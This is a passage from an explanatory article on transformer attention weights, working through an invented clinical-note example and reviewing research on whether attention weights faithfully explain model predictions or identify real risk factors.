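# Attention weights in language models as a guide to relevant context and risk factors

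## How attention works and what is claimed for it

Attention is the operation a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention. For each word it processes, a transformer computes attention weights, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that set how much each word so far contributes to the next step of the computation.

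Attention weights are easy to extract and display, for example by colouring each word of a medical record according to its weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, call the analysis of attention weights "a standard approach" to interpreting language models, though they go on to criticise it. Some developers of risk models read the heavily weighted words in a patient's record, a code change or a company report as the details that led the model to predict trouble, and sometimes as the details that make trouble more likely. Whether the weights support either interpretation depends on what they do inside the network.

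### From text to vectors

Before a transformer can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A common word is usually one token, while a drug name may be four or five. The model's context is all the text it takes as input when it produces the next token.

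Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training. In the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion adjustable numbers in all, each vector is 4,096 numbers long. A token starts with the same vector wherever it occurs, even though a word's meaning depends on its surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a chicken that did not cross the road because "it" was too tired, or because "it" was too wide. The word "it" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and to the road in the second, but its starting vector is the same in both. This is common in medical notes, where "pain" has the same starting vector after "severe" as after "denies". A transformer uses attention to bring information from the neighbouring words into the vector for "pain".

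The model also needs information about word order. The original transformer added a second vector to each token's vector, based only on the token's position. Many later models build position into the attention computation itself.

### One attention head

An attention head computes one set of attention weights. A model has many heads, but one is enough to show the arithmetic.

In an invented example, a language model receives the note "Vaccinated smoker, wheezing", followed by the word "risk". It has to continue with "high" or "low", meaning the patient's risk of coming back with a chest infection in the winter. For simplicity, each word counts as one token and the punctuation doesn't count. The model makes its prediction at the last position, "risk", so that is the position to follow.

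The head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of learned numbers, which gives three shorter vectors:

- the query, which stands for the current position when the head compares it with the others;
- the key, which stands for a position when the head compares the current one with it;
- the value vector, which holds what a position will contribute to the result.

To compare "risk" with "smoker", the head takes the dot product of the query at "risk" and the key at "smoker", which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The more the two vectors point the same way, the larger the result. The head then divides this result by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, explains that if the numbers in both vectors are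 independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries produce more extreme scores. Extreme scores make the next step close to all-or-nothing, which leaves almost no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the matrices.

Say that the scaled scores for the four positions come out as 2, 1, 0 and 0. A function called the softmax turns them into weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

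weight on position j = exp(score j) / sum of exp(score k) over all positions k

Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which total 12.11, so the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. In the last step, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. Real value vectors have 64 or 128 unlabeled numbers. In this example they have two, and the rest of the model treats the first as evidence for "high" and the second as evidence for "low".

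| Token | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 2 | 0.61 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.06) |
| smoker | 1 | 0.22 | (2, 0) | (0.45, 0) |
| wheezing | 0 | 0.08 | (3, 0) | (0.25, 0) |
| risk | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | 1 | | (0.70, 0.06) |

The weights in the table are rounded, but the products use the unrounded values. The head's result at "risk" is (0.70, 0.06), which clearly leans towards "high". Another learned matrix expands this result back to full length, and the model adds it to the vector at "risk".

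Vaswani and colleagues write the whole computation, for all positions at once, as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and value vectors stacked into matrices.

Two properties of the softmax affect how the weights can be interpreted. First, the weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all four scores would leave them unchanged. A weight of 0.61 is therefore a share relative to the rest of the context, and the same word could get far less in a longer note. Second, the weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot give everything a low weight, even when nothing in the text is useful to it. In practice, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, called an attention sink, although that token carries little information.

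In an attention head, the queries and keys determine the weights, and the value vectors determine what the weights multiply. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the choice of which tokens to take information from "completely separable" from the choice of what information to take. A reader therefore cannot work out the last column of the table above from the weight column alone.

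### Many heads, many layers

A transformer is a stack of layers, each made up of a set of attention heads that work in parallel and a feed-forward network.

Every head has its own three matrices, so different heads can give high weights to different words. In the note, one head might connect "smoker" with "wheezing" while another links each word to the one before it. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer. They argued that a single head has to average over everything it needs from the text, which blurs the result. The model sums the contributions of all heads in the layer.

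The feed-forward layer then processes the vector at each position separately, using the same learned numbers at every position. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, attention heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve stored facts. For instance, once a head has brought "smoker" to the position of "wheezing", a feed-forward layer there could turn the combination into something like "possible chronic lung disease", which neither word means by itself.

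Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its result to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total at a position is called the residual stream. According to Barez and colleagues, the vector at any depth is, apart from some rescaling, the token's starting vector plus everything that the heads and feed-forward layers have added at that position so far. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the stream at a position mostly represents the current token in the early layers and the likely next token in the last layers.

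Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between token positions, because the feed-forward layers process each position separately. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on tracing data through applications that use language models, bases its theory on this fact, which is the best reason to take attention weights seriously. If "smoker" affected the word the model produces after "risk", at least one attention head carried that effect, and its weight on the position it read from was above zero.

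However, the route may be indirect. A head in layer 3 may copy information from "smoker" to "wheezing", and a head in layer 20 may then copy it from "wheezing" to "risk". The weight in layer 20 falls on "wheezing", although the information came from "smoker". Some newer designs weaken the argument in another way. *Sightline* describes hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers. These also move information between positions but produce no attention weights.

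In all models that write from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that the softmax gives it a weight of exactly zero. Without the mask, training would be pointless, because the model learns by predicting the next token and could copy it from the text. "Vaccinated" comes first in the invented note, so it can draw only on itself and gives itself a weight of 1 in every head. Its vector can never pick up that the patient smokes, although the vector at "smoker" can pick up the vaccination. Only the last position can draw on the complete note.

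Depth also restricts what a head can use. A head in layer 5 can take from other positions only what the first four layers have put there. If another position computes a useful result only in layer 20, the head cannot use it, and the model may have to compute it again, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities. These probabilities allow a model that predicts the next word to give a risk estimate. In *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement*, Wei, Shao and colleagues (2026) further trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on patient records from Tanzania. They required the model to answer in a fixed sentence, with a slot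 for "possibly" or "unlikely" to drop out of care, so they could read the risk from the probabilities of the words in that slot.

A model of that size has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. On a record of 500 tokens, each head computes 125,250 weights that the causal mask does not force to zero, or about 128 million across all heads for a single patient. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 128 heads, more than 16,000 heads. Any reported figure for "the attention" that a model gave to a word is therefore a summary, which depends on the heads, layers and positions someone chose to include.

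### Where the idea came from

Attention began in machine translation. In the neural translation systems of the early 2010s, an encoder network compressed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length, and a decoder network wrote the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck, so their system kept a vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it scored all the source positions, turned the scores into weights with a softmax and used the weighted sum of the vectors.

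On English-to-French translation, the new system scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for the older design with the same training data. The older design got rapidly worse as sentences grew longer. The new one held up even on sentences of 50 words or more, which is what one would expect if the bottleneck had been the trouble. (The new system also had an encoder that read the sentence in both directions, so attention was not the only thing that differed.)

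Bahdanau and colleagues then plotted the weights for four sentences, three of them picked at random, and found that they looked like word alignments, which are lists that match source words to translated words. French renders "European Economic Area" in reverse order as "zone économique européenne", and the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further on. The weights for the French article "l'" covered both "the" and "man", as they should, because the form of a French article depends on the noun after it. They wrote that the plots show "which positions in the source sentence were considered more important". Their main term was "alignment", which appears over 20 times in the paper, while "attention" appears only 3 times, according to *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022).

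Translation was an easy task on which to start interpreting attention weights, because anyone who knows English and French can check whether "zone" belongs with "Area". The weights of a model that predicts which patients will fall ill can't be checked this way, because nobody knows beforehand which words in the record ought to matter, and the purpose is often to find out.

The transformer followed in 2017. Earlier systems had added attention to networks that processed a sentence word by word. Vaswani and colleagues dropped the word-by-word processing and kept the attention. They justified the design by its speed and its ability to learn connections between distant words, and mentioned as a side benefit that it "could yield more interpretable models". In support, they printed examples of heads whose weights seemed to follow sentence structure, but they did not test whether those weights explained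 the model's output.

### Three claims

Current medical literature includes both ideas from the early papers, that attention finds the relevant words and that its weights show which words those were. Fuellen, Jarchow and Põder (2026), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, an overview for clinicians, write that attention enables a model "to identify and prioritize relevant information within a text", such as particular symptoms or lab values, while it ignores less pertinent data. Their evidence for this is thin, and they are open about it. They obtained their list of topics by prompting GPT-o1, an OpenAI model, and they treat its answers as hypotheses because a model's account of its own workings may not match what it computes. Their example is a study in which ChatGPT-4 drew up a sensible rehabilitation plan for a stroke patient. The plan is evidence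 that the model used the case description, but the example doesn't involve attention weights and so provides no evidence about them.

Wei and colleagues define attention scores as weights that indicate "the relative importance of each token when predicting the output". ("Scores" more often means the numbers that go into the softmax.) They treat the words with the highest weights, among them "sex", "age" and "missed appointments", as the factors most critical for predicting the outcomes.

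Statements like these run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Attention lets the model use relevant context. This concerns what the mechanism makes possible, and one can test it by comparing models with and without it, as Bahdanau and colleagues did.
2. The weights show what the model relied on. This concerns a particular prediction, and testing it means changing parts of the input or the computation to see whether the prediction changes.
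3. What the weights pick out are risk factors, features that go with a higher chance of the bad outcome in the world. This concerns patients, programs or companies, and no amount of work on the model alone can settle it.

The invented note shows how much they can differ. The head brought information about smoking and wheezing to the position where the model makes its prediction, and that information shifted the prediction towards "high". Both are sensible to consider when the question is about chest infections, so attention did let the model use relevant context.

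A doctor who sees only the weights, with "Vaccinated" at 0.61 in the darkest colour, would wrongly conclude that this word is the main reason for the prediction. Its value vector is almost zero, so setting that vector to exactly zero, with the weights unchanged, leaves the evidence for "high" at 0.70. Doing the same to "smoker" lowers it to 0.25. The lean towards "high" comes entirely from two words that together received 0.31 of the weight.

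Deleting "Vaccinated" from the note would give a different result. The softmax would divide the word's share of attention among the three remaining words, and the evidence for "high" would rise from 0.70 to 1.79. On this test the word has a large effect, but it lowers the evidence for high risk rather than raising it, as the doctor had assumed it did.

The claim about risk factors also fails, because vaccination does not raise anyone's risk of a chest infection, and a vaccine against flu or pneumonia should lower it. The claim would fail even if the weights matched how much the head relies on each word. If "Vaccinated", the word with the highest weight, had a value vector of (0, 1) instead of (0, 0.1), it would also make the largest single contribution to the sum. The head's result would then be (0.70, 0.61), which still leans towards "high", even though the most heavily weighted word is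 the only favourable fact in the note.

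## What "relevant" can mean and how each meaning is measured

Someone who calls "smoker" a relevant word in a patient's record may mean any of four things:

- The word bears on the question, so a careful reader would use it to find the answer.
- The word influences the output, so the model's prediction changes when someone removes it.
- The word is plausible as a reason, so an expert who sees it highlighted finds it convincing.
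- The word names a risk factor, so patients with that feature have the bad outcome more often.

Researchers measure bearing by asking people to mark the evidence in a text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven such datasets, including film reviews, yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles and reports of clinical trials. In one of the seven, according to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), annotators had to highlight the words that justify the correct answer. Their labels describe the text and the question, and don't depend on any model. Annotators agree fairly well. Six of the datasets scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

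Influence is measured by ablation, which means removing part of the text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a set of tokens as influential if removing it would substantially change what the model writes. Influence is therefore specific to each model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared the effects of such removals across pairs of language models that answered the same yes/no questions. The median agreement was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words.

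Plausibility takes a panel of experts and a rating scale. A risk factor takes outcome data, such as a count of how many smokers and non-smokers came back with a chest infection. (Whether smoking also causes the infections is a further question.)

A word can be relevant in any of these senses without being relevant in another. The first case in the table comes from *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026), and the other five are invented.

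| Relevant as | Not relevant as | Case |
|---|---|---|
| bearing | influence | A manual states that a certain command works in version 1 of a software library. This answers the user's question, but the model already knew it and gives the same answer without the manual. |
| plausibility | bearing | The question is whether the patient had a chest infection last winter. A doctor finds the highlighted word "amoxicillin" convincing. The full record shows that the antibiotic was for a tooth. |
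| bearing | risk factor | "Never smoked" helps to answer whether the risk is high, but it goes with fewer infections. |
| plausibility | influence | A doctor approves of the highlighted word "smoker". The model took its prediction from the clinic's letterhead and makes the same one with "smoker" deleted. |
| influence | risk factor | The surname "Winter" raises the predicted risk of a winter infection. People called Winter fall ill no more often than others. |
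| plausibility | risk factor | "Lives on a main road" convinces a doctor, because fumes irritate the lungs. In this town, people on main roads get no more infections than anyone else. |

In practice, a document often bears on a model's answer without influencing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied models that cite documents for their answers. Such a model may produce an answer from its training and then cite a document that supports it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations did not reflect use of the document.

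### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Attention weights become an attribution when someone interprets them as such scores. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing even when the model's prediction is wrong.

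A doctor judges a highlighted word by comparing it with medical knowledge. "Smoker" would pass whether or not the model used it, so the doctor's approval doesn't show whether the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they wouldn't need one. They also reject human labels as a test of faithfulness because an attribution should explain the model's mistakes too, and the true reason for a mistake often looks silly. If a prediction depended on the surname "Winter", a faithful attribution would highlight the surname, and the doctor would reject the highlight.

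Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that is convincing but false. They also warn that better decisions by people who see an explanation don't prove that the explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction.

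Researchers have mixed up the two qualities. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, call attention faithful if it gives most of its weight to the words that matter for the decision, and let a human reader judge which words those are. By that definition, attention on the surname "Winter" is unfaithful even when the surname decided the prediction.

Approval could still be indirect evidence if plausible explanations also tended to be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation for explanations that models wrote in sentences, with GPT-4o rating the plausibility, but the paper urges caution because the sample was small. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call plausibility and faithfulness independent, meaning that an explanation can have either without the other. The two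 could still be correlated, but anyone who wants to rely on a correlation has to use ablations to establish it for the model and task at hand.

### Four measures of faithfulness

The note "Vaccinated smoker, wheezing" is short enough to try every ablation. Suppose the single attention head from the invented example were the whole model, and its two numbers were the final scores for "high" and "low". The full note scored 0.70 for "high" and 0.06 for "low", which a softmax turns into a probability of 0.654 for "high". The table gives this probability for every set of words that can remain, always followed by "risk".

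| Words left | Probability of "high" | Sum of attention weights | Sum of removal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, smoker, wheezing | 0.654 | 0.91 | −0.06 |
| smoker, wheezing | 0.857 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Vaccinated, wheezing | 0.560 | 0.69 | −0.15 |
| Vaccinated, smoker | 0.604 | 0.83 | −0.11 |
| Vaccinated | 0.478 | 0.61 | −0.20 |
| smoker | 0.812 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| wheezing | 0.818 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
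| none | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show two alternative attributions. One uses the attention weights as scores. The other scores each word by how much the probability falls when only that word is removed, which gives −0.20 for "Vaccinated", 0.09 for "smoker" and 0.05 for "wheezing".

DeYoung and colleagues use a pair of measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it processes the text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

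comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone should be enough to maintain that confidence. The word with the highest attention weight is "Vaccinated". Highlighting it gives a comprehensiveness of 0.654 − 0.857 = −0.203, so the model becomes more confident without it, and a sufficiency of 0.654 − 0.478 = 0.176. Highlighting "smoker" and "wheezing" instead improves both scores, with a comprehensiveness of 0.176 and a sufficiency of −0.203.

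Both results depend on how many words one highlights, so DeYoung and colleagues also average them over several lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such measures can still compare methods unfairly when their scores remove different amounts of information, and proposes a correction. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applies the same two tests to Llama 3.1 and other recent models under the names "disruption" and "recovery".

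The top-k drop works with logarithms. In the version of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Y is whatever the model wrote in response to the input X:

top-k drop = log P(Y given X) − log P(Y given X without the k highest-scoring pieces)

With natural logarithms and k = 2, the top words by removal score are "smoker" and "wheezing", and the drop is log 0.654 − log 0.478 = 0.31. The top words by attention weight are "Vaccinated" and "smoker", and the drop is log 0.654 − log 0.818 = −0.22. A difference in logarithms measures proportional change, so a fall from 0.08 to 0.02 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The measure therefore works for whole sentences, which always have a tiny probability.

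The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, including those of the pieces at the bottom of the ranking. A researcher removes random sets of pieces, typically each piece with a probability of one half, and records the probability of Y each time. The attribution's prediction for each ablation is the sum of the scores of the pieces that remain:

LDS = rank correlation between the actual probabilities and the predicted sums

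The result is 1 if the predictions put the ablations in the right order and −1 if they reverse it. The three-word note allows only eight combinations, so we can use them all. The attention weights get an LDS of −0.12, slightly worse than no information, and the removal scores get 0.83. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-k drop and the LDS to test AT2, their method for combining the weights of many heads.

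DeYoung and colleagues used these measures on seven datasets to compare the plausibility and faithfulness of attention weights, gradients (how much the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly) and LIME, which fits a simple model to the results of many ablations. Attention agreed best with the human labels on five of the datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. On the yes/no questions, attention scored 0.525 for ranking the marked words first, against about 0.07 for the other two, but its comprehensiveness was 0.010, against 0.024 and 0.028. LIME had an advantage on comprehensiveness because it learns from ablations. The models were also small, with a single attention step on top of a network that processes text one word at a time, so the figures don't apply to large language models.

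### When the note says it twice

Suppose a longer invented note mentions "smoker" twice and "wheezing" once, and the model's predicted risk is 0.80. Removing either "smoker" lowers the prediction to 0.78, but removing both lowers it to 0.40. Removing only "wheezing" lowers it to 0.70, removing "wheezing" and one "smoker" lowers it to 0.68, and removing all three words lowers it to 0.30. The rest of the note doesn't affect the prediction.

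| Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Top-k drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| one "smoker" | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| both mentions of "smoker" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| "wheezing" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| a word without influence | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Removing one word at a time makes "wheezing" seem five times as important as either mention of "smoker", although removing both mentions of "smoker" has four times the effect of removing "wheezing". *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents, where a duplicate does the work of whichever agent is missing.

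Comprehensiveness and the top-k drop also understate a repeated word's influence when the highlight covers only one mention. Sufficiency reveals this error, because one "smoker" alone nearly restores the prediction and so gets a low score, whereas a word without influence doesn't restore it. Low scores on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency are therefore a sign of redundancy.

The LDS penalizes the one-at-a-time scores (0.10 for "wheezing", 0.02 for each "smoker") only slightly. They get 0.85, while scores that split the joint effect of the two mentions of "smoker" evenly, at 0.20 each, get 0.93. No set of scores can reach 1 here, because the LDS adds up scores and the effects of redundant words are not additive. "Wheezing" would need a higher score than "smoker" because "wheezing" plus one "smoker" gives a higher risk than two mentions of "smoker", but it would also need a lower score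 because one "smoker" alone gives a higher risk than "wheezing" alone. *ContextCite* (2024), which introduced the top-k drop for this purpose, found lower LDS values for single words than for sentences, and suggests that words may depend on each other more strongly.

Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search long documents for every place that states a fact needed to answer a question, with two human reviewers checking a sample. For 14 of 26 questions about financial reports, they found a copy outside the passage that the benchmark counts as the evidence. They then tested four models, each on 25 to 32 questions that had such copies and that the model had already answered correctly. The models still answered 76% to 94% of these questions correctly with the official passage masked,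 compared with 20% to 53% with every copy masked.

Masking every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of masks could show that. Someone also has to find the copies first, and if the model learned the fact in training, masking the note cannot remove what it learned. Trinh and colleagues observe that the top-k drop and the LDS cannot expose this problem because they also rely on removal.

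### Is ablated text a fair test?

All four measures run the model on text with parts missing, which is unlike the text it was trained on. The prediction may change because information is missing or because the remaining text is unusual.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that this objection needs a better argument. They reply that, for one trained model, the prediction clearly changed because somebody replaced the words. They are concerned instead that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. If a researcher explains a prediction by replacing the word with a blank token, every score depends on the model's output for the blank. The blank never occurred in training,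 so accidents such as the network's random starting values largely determine that output.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this weakness by adding a component that detects ablated texts and changes the model's response to them. On the clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's performance on whole texts stayed the same.

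One response is a procedure known as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Researchers delete the top-scoring 10% of tokens from every text in the dataset, train a new model on what remains, and repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. Each new model is therefore tested on texts with gaps like those it was trained on. If the attribution is faithful, performance should fall faster than after random deletions. But the test is unreliable when texts contain redundant information. If a text contains "smoker" twice and the attribution highlights only one, the new model learns from the other, and a faithful attribution appears no better than a random one.

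Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore remove words recursively. After each round of removal, they retrain the model and use it to compute new scores, so the second "smoker" gets a high score and is removed next. On hospital records labelled for diabetes, which contain much redundant information, only the recursive version could show that gradients were faithful.

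Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that recursive removal still has three weaknesses. It tests a type of model on a task, so its results may not apply to the particular model that made a prediction. It requires many rounds of training, which is difficult for large language models. The deletions can also reveal the correct label. For example, if "bad" is deleted only from negative reviews, any review that still contains it must be positive. This leak can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

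Another reply is to keep the model and change how words are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the text intact and block the chosen tokens inside the model, so that every attention head gives them zero weight. Hase and colleagues compared this method with four alternatives on two small transformers, measuring how much accuracy remained after random words were removed. Accuracy held up best when they blocked attention or inserted a blank token. Replacing a word's vector with zeros, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* does, reduced accuracy by up to 10 points more than the blank token did in one of the comparisons.

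However, the model still does not operate normally when a token is blocked, because that token's share of the weight goes to the other tokens, just as it does when "Vaccinated" is deleted from the three-word note.

Hase and colleagues prefer to prepare the model by also training it on a copy of each training text with most of the words removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes such preparation part of the definition of faithfulness, so ablations of an ordinary model cannot establish faithfulness. That requirement seems too strict for testing whether a prediction depends on a word, but reasonable for studying what the model has learned to treat as evidence.

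In Hase and colleagues' experiments, the preparation lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, and the prepared models handled missing words far better. Their comprehensiveness scores were up to 24 points lower than those of ordinary models, which suggests that part of the usual score comes from ablated text being unlike the text the model was trained on. Random starting values may still affect the results somewhat, and a hospital that has bought a finished model and cannot retrain it cannot use the method.

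## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction

People who treat attention weights as an explanation usually rely on an argument like this:

1. An attention weight multiplies what a position passes on.
2. A position with a larger weight therefore has a larger effect on the output.
3. The weights therefore explain the output.

Attention is defined as multiplying each input's representation by a weight. The claim that these weights explain a trained model's predictions has to be tested. Jain and Wallace (2019) wrote in *Attention is not Explanation* that many papers assumed this claim but nobody they knew of had formally tested it. One of the two had himself presented attention as a way to interpret models.

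Most of the experiments in the dispute used recurrent classifiers, which are simpler than today's language models. A recurrent network (usually a type called an LSTM) reads a text one word at a time, in both directions, and produces a vector called a hidden state for each word. A single attention head then combines the hidden states, and an output layer turns the result into a prediction, such as "positive review". Each word has only one weight, so there is no need to choose among heads and layers. If attention weights explain predictions in any model, they should do so in this one. The one complication is that the hidden state for a word such as "smoker" can also hold information about other words in the text, such as "wheezing".

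### Do larger weights have larger effects?

Jain and Wallace trained such classifiers on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and questions about short stories. They compared the attention weights with two other attributions, gradients and leave-one-out scores, the latter computed by removing one word at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs.

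The average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. For leave-one-out scores it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the mixing of words in the hidden states causes much of the low agreement, because each weight applies to a hidden state but the coloured display shows it on a word.

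The low figures could partly be noise. A discharge summary of 2,000 words contains many irrelevant words with tiny weights, and how these rank against each other hardly matters. Jain and Wallace reply that the same noise should have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet that agreement was higher by more than 0.2 on average. They concede that attention might still agree well with the other scores on the top few words. This is a large concession because someone looking at a coloured record would notice those words.

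*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a later objection by Neely and colleagues. They argue that agreement between two methods is a valid test only if one of them is nearly ideal, and that many attribution methods agree poorly with each other. Gradients are not ideal in newer models. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradients on seven language models, using a win rate on which 50% is chance. In 18 of 56 English tests that deleted words, the win rate was below 50%, and most of these failures came from gradients. Attention's win rate ranged from 44% (GPT-2 on film reviews) to 86% (Llama 3.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another).

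In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They did this after the network had computed the hidden states, so they were testing whether a weight shows the importance of a hidden state rather than of a word. They call this the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

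Their classifiers predicted the topic of a question or the rating in a review, with five or ten possible answers. Some gave attention weights to words, while others combined the words of each sentence and then gave weights to the sentences.

Zeroing the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than zeroing a randomly chosen one. Where it did not, the two weights were usually close. This supports using an input's weight to infer its effect. However, the difference in effect was often negligible, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models that weighted sentences, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, although the average text had between 4 and 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly due to redundancy, because several sentences in a question about sports may reveal its topic.

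They then zeroed weights one after another until the decision changed, and compared different orders of removal. Removing the highest attention weights first usually took fewer removals than a random order. It took more than ordering the weights by gradient, meaning how much the model's confidence in its decision changes with each weight. In every model that combined information from different words before the attention step, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In recurrent models that weighted hundreds of words, the decision often changed only after most of the weights had been zeroed.

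The invented note about the vaccinated smoker shows how this can happen. If we remove words in order of attention, the prediction stays at "high" after "Vaccinated" and "smoker" are gone, and also removing "wheezing" only produces a tie. Removing only "smoker" and "wheezing" changes the prediction to "low". "Vaccinated" does badly on this test because it counts against "high". Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test only measures support for the answer the model chose, and that high weights might also mark words that favour another answer.

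When Serrano and Smith removed the mixing step, so that each word reached the attention head separately, decisions changed much sooner, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This fits what Jain and Wallace found. A recurrent network spreads the evidence over many hidden states, so no single weight matters much. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which seems right for these models. A larger weight makes a larger effect more likely, but there are too many exceptions to rely on it for a single patient or review.

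### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested the last step of the argument. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, changing the weights should change the prediction.

In the invented note, the weights 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 give a probability of 0.654 for "high". Weights of 0 for "Vaccinated" and "smoker", 0.21 for "wheezing" and 0.79 for "risk" give the same probability. A doctor who saw the second set would conclude that smoking played no part in the prediction.

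Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, leaving the hidden states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. This change was small for many texts, even when one word had originally held a large share of the weight. In a negative film review, for example, the weight was concentrated on the word "waste", but shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

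They then searched, separately for each text, for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost the same:

maximize JSD(new weights, original weights)

subject to: change in prediction ≤ ε

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. The two sets of weights for the invented note have a JSD of 0.47. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. On most datasets, they found new weights for many texts whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. In the film review, the new weights were higher for "was" than for "waste", and the model gave the same probability as before that the review was negative. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible" for the prediction.

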